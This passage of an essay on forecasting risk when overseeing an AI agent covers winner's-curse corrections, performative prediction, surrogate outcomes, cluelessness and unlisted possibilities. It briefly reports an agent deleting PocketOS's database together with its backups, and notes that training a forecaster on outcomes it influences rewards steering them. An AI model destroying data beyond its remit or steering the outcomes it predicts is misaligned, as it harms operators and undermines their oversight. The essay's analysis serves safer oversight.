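Here τ and s are the standard deviations of the true risks and the errors, respectively. In the example all the true risks are the same, so τ and b are zero and the correction moves every forecast to 10%. If the true risks also had a standard deviation of 3 points, b would be one half. The lowest of 20 forecasts would then average about 2.1%, and the correction would raise it to 6.0%, which is the average true risk of the actions picked this way.

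Shrinking forecasts toward the average can change which action looks best, but only if their errors differ in size. Suppose the true risks average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points. A forecast of 4% with a typical error of 6 points becomes 8.8%, while a forecast of 6% with a typical error of 1 point becomes 6.4%. The overseer should therefore choose the second action, although its original forecast was higher.

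The correction depends on knowing the average, the spread of the true risks and the size of the errors. An overseer can estimate these from past forecasts and outcomes, but has little evidence for them when an agent proposes a new kind of action.

Whether a correction is worthwhile also depends on what the forecast is for. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several corrections in simulated experiments. Uncorrected averages did well at picking the best option. Cross-fitting, which uses one part of the data to choose and another to estimate, was better at predicting how the chosen option would perform, unless the options differed a lot. An overseer whose forecasts are all about equally reliable can therefore rank actions by the raw forecasts, but should correct the forecast for the top-ranked action before comparing it with a ceiling.

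Separate data may not be enough when a model has to predict the results of untried decisions. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the placement of refugees in cities, using data in which no placement rule could do better than random assignment. A standard method that judges placements with a predictive model still estimated employment gains of about 60%. They show that training a second model on separate data doesn't reliably solve this, because both models can be wrong in the same direction, for example where data are scarce.

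A study found that 53 of 55 recent papers in one management journal judged decisions by a model's predictions. Reweighting the results of randomised decisions, as with the migration log, is a safer check because it uses only outcomes that happened. The researchers whose placement method the simulation copied have since used such a check to establish real gains. A few random approvals are therefore a better check on a gate than a second forecaster trained on the same incidents.

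### Forecasts that people react to

Suppose a company publishes the probability f of an outage, and customers respond by moving work away from the database. The higher the forecast, the more work they move, so the true outage rate becomes

0.30 − 0.5 × f

Before anyone published forecasts, the rate was 30%. Each percentage point in a published forecast lowers the rate by half a point, so if a forecaster relies on the old data and announces 30%, the actual rate will be 15%. Only a forecast of 20% would be accurate, since 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.20.

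*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. In one example, a bank charges a customer a higher interest rate because it expects them to default, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that sends so many drivers down the fastest road that the road is no longer the fastest.

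The usual response is to retrain the forecaster on the latest data, which works here. After announcing 30% and seeing 15%, the forecaster announces 15% and sees 22.5%, then announces 22.5% and sees 18.75%. Each round halves the distance from 20%. But if customers reacted more strongly, so that the rate was 0.40 − f, a forecast of 40% would lead to no outages, the next forecast of 0% would lead to a rate of 40%, and the forecaster would alternate between the two forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasts and the measure of error meets certain conditions.

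A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have been more accurate for the outcomes that followed it. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each possible forecast is scored on the outcomes it would lead to. Error in the table is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an outage counts as 1 and no outage as 0.

| Announced forecast | Outage rate that follows | Average squared error |
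|---|---|---|
| 20% (stable) | 20% | 0.160 |
| 27.5% (optimal) | 16.25% | 0.149 |
| 30% (from old data) | 15% | 0.150 |
| 60% | 0% | 0.360 |

Only the stable forecast is honest, but it has a higher error than the exaggerated forecast of 27.5%. Exaggeration makes outages rarer, and rarer events are easier to predict. Training a forecaster on outcomes it influenced therefore rewards it for steering them, which consequence invariance is meant to rule out. If the company cares more about avoiding outages than about accuracy, a forecast of 60% looks best. But customers would probably stop believing that forecast after a few weeks without an outage, and the formula would no longer hold.

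Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it wrong (recounted in Perdomo 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, proved that there are self-confirming forecasts, which remain accurate after people react to them. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently however people react, provided it may sometimes choose between forecasts at random.

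Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can have the largest possible error. In his example, the true rate is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. A forecaster who randomly announces either 50% or very slightly more is almost exactly right about the rate. But each outcome is then a coin toss, and the squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this example. If the forecaster announced 0%, the event would happen only 1% of the time and the error would be 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining leads to the worst forecast.

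Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stable forecasts are nevertheless easier to find and check than optimal ones. One can check a stable forecast against the outcomes that follow it, but confirming that a forecast is optimal requires knowing what would have followed every other possible forecast.

A forecast can do harm while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy only to the cancer patients it expects to live longest. Its model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they lose the treatment, even though such tumours respond better to radiotherapy. These patients now die sooner than before, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and makes the model look better at telling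 them apart. The same could happen if a company assigned its best engineers only to migrations with a low forecast risk.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model should be judged by how its use changes treatment and outcomes, not by monitoring its accuracy. An overseer could publish forecasts for a random half of the databases and compare outages between the halves. Another partial remedy is to forecast the outcome of each response separately. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that the bank could predict default at each interest rate. The company could likewise forecast the outage rate if customers move their work and the rate if they don't. Separate forecasts fail if people also react in ways the forecasts don't mention.

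### Predicting late effects from early signs

Forecasts made before an action become less accurate the further ahead they look. If the overseer can try the action on a small scale, they can also predict its distant result from early signs, which statisticians call surrogate outcomes. For a migration, these might be the queue length and the number of failed queries in the first hour.

To use the method, an analyst learns from past records how the late outcome depends on the early signs, measures those signs in a new experiment, and then compares the predicted late outcomes of the two groups. In *The Surrogate Index* (2019), Athey, Chetty and colleagues combine several early signs into one prediction. They tested this on a job-training experiment in California that followed people for nine years. Employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect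 on average employment over the nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from the full data.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind this approach. There must be no hidden confounders of the treatment and the outcome, as in a randomised experiment. The early signs must have the same relationship to the late outcome in the old records as in the new experiment. Once we know the early signs and the starting conditions, also knowing who received the treatment must not help us predict the late outcome.

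The last assumption fails if some of the effect bypasses the early signs. A database migration that silently drops a rule between two tables may leave queue lengths and the number of failed queries unchanged for days, so an overseer who watches only those will predict no harm.

Predicting a late outcome from an early sign can fail even when the whole effect runs through the early sign. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) shows this with a small example. In a database version of the example, the queue equals the load, plus 1 after a migration, and the later delay equals the queue plus the load. Migrating therefore adds 1 to the delay. In old records without migrations, the queue equals the load, so the delay is always twice the queue. An analyst who learned from those records would see the migration lengthen the queue by 1 and predict 2 extra units of delay. The prediction is wrong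 because the load affects both the queue and the delay, which confounds the relationship between them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is a well-known case in which drugs improved an early sign but increased deaths. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, so doctors expected drugs that suppress them to save lives. The trial compared the drugs with a placebo in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died, more than twice the rate in the placebo group, where 26 of 743 had died.

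Such reversals seem to be rare for ordinary changes to online services. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where experts from 15 platforms largely agreed that early and late effects usually have the same sign. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. The size of an effect changes more often than its sign. At Pinterest, the gain in daily users from one feature shrank from 7% to 2.5%. At Pandora, the effects of extra advertising could more than double between two months and a year.

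The exceptions often involve quality. Facebook turned off the parts of its ranking system that penalised clickbait and similar content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues also report that a measure's early value is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value. This is little help with outages, because the participants named infrequent events as an exception, and a first hour without an outage is weak evidence about the rest of the week.

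Researchers also can't reliably tell from the data when a surrogate is misleading. Chen tested the approach on an email campaign with 64,000 customers. The estimated effect was off by 24.9%, and intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 7.2% of the time. A statistical check for this failure raised a warning in only 11% of the tests.

The best reply is to follow some cases to the end. People usually join an experiment at different times, so the final outcome is known for the earliest participants when only early signs are available for the others. Chen recommends a method that predicts the outcome for everyone and uses the known outcomes to correct the predictions. The completed cases must resemble a random sample of all cases. They won't if, for example, the first databases to migrate were those with little traffic. The method also needs enough completed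 outcomes of each kind. In one test with rare purchases, its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 85% of the time, and outages may be even rarer than those purchases.

### The argument from cluelessness

Any follow-up period leaves out the effects that come after it. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that we are clueless about most consequences of our actions, and presented this as a problem for consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends entirely on its consequences. *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term* (Friederich, 2025) reviews the debate that followed.

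To illustrate the problem, Hilary Greaves gives the example of someone who helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which can change when a couple conceives a child and therefore which child is born. Everything that child does is also a consequence of helping the old lady. Greaves rejects the reply that such effects fade over time, since one changed birth leads to others. She also sees no reason to assume that the good and bad effects will balance out.

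Her own reply is that we should judge actions by the consequences we can reasonably expect. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either more likely. The two possibilities therefore cancel out in the calculation, though the actual effects may still differ. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Friederich thinks the probabilities need not match exactly. Helping the lady makes it more likely that you will later befriend her, for example. He requires only that we have no reason to expect the unforeseeable effects of one action to be substantially better overall than those of the other.

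Complex cluelessness arises when there are reasons on both sides and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation that saves children from malaria. Saving them may increase the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The effects on population could outweigh the direct benefit, which is all that trials of such programmes measure.

An overseer may face both kinds. A migration that slows a booking site for half a second may change which customer gets the last seat on a flight, but the overseer has no reason to prefer either customer. Letting an agent carry out all migrations is harder to judge, because it might free engineers to find faults before they cause outages or leave them too out of practice to fix the next outage.

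Friederich argues that efforts to do good in the near term can largely avoid the problem. He distinguishes effects that depend on countless details from systematic effects, which would occur under a wide range of circumstances. A child saved from malaria could grow up to be a brutal military leader, but this depends on so many coincidences that it is a case of simple cluelessness, and donors can ignore it. Systematic effects matter, but people can study them. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined whether free mosquito nets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, harm local net sellers, cause problems of unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent tasks. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefit. On population, Friederich points out that living standards have risen for decades despite predictions of collapse.

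This reply is convincing for activities with a long record and for side effects that someone has thought to investigate. It doesn't cover systematic effects missing from GiveWell's list.

Greaves prefers to choose actions from the start for their effects on the very long term, such as a lower risk of human extinction. Friederich doubts that this avoids complex cluelessness. Research on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example, might limit climate change but might also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions. Reducing nuclear arsenals could make a first strike more tempting. Such projects have no past record to check for side effects.

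### Possibilities missing from the list

Being unaware of a possible outcome is different from giving it a low probability. If the overseer lists an outcome with a probability of 0.1%, it still counts in the average, evidence can make it more probable, and it can be decisive if the harm is large enough. An outcome that nobody has thought of has no probability at all, and the probabilities of the listed outcomes add up to 100% without it. Evidence can't make it more probable until someone adds it to the list.

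The overseer can add "something else" to the list of theories. In the billing example, the average risk of an outage over the three theories was 5.2%. If "something else" gets 5% and the theories share the remaining 95%, the risk lies between 4.9% and 9.9%, depending on whether "something else" never causes an outage or always does. Past incidents may help to set the 5%. If one outage in ten had a cause that nobody had listed, the overseer should expect more outages of that kind. But the entry doesn't show what to look for, and the risk estimate for postponing the migration needs a similar entry.

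Caution alone can't resolve this, because inaction also has unforeseen effects. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill describe how a strict duty to avoid harm could require us to avoid acting altogether, if we can never rule out that an action will cause serious harm. Caution is more useful when it limits the size of a mistake, as when an agent migrates ten databases before the other 990. If an unknown fault causes an outage in 20% of migrated databases, the first ten have an 89% chance of revealing it. If it affects 1%, the chance is about 10%. This trial will also miss a fault that appears only after most of the databases have been migrated.

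When an action is reversible, the overseer doesn't need to know what might go wrong, only how to notice it and undo the action. Restoring a database table's old structure can end an outage even if nobody understands the cause. But it can't recover the orders customers placed elsewhere, and it may come too late if inconsistent data have been spreading for a month. The means of undoing the action must also survive it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted its backups.

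Deferring a decision helps if the overseer will learn something in the meantime and can still act afterwards. It may be especially valuable under complex cluelessness, where, as Friederich notes, more evidence can completely reverse a judgement. But waiting has its own risks, and it teaches the overseer little about an unknown effect that only the action would reveal.

A small trial can reveal such an effect, but trials have consequences too. Friederich suggests that even limited tests of methods for reflecting sunlight could weaken the will to cut emissions. Similarly, engineers may start to rely on a migration agent during its trial period, before anyone knows whether it is safe to do so.
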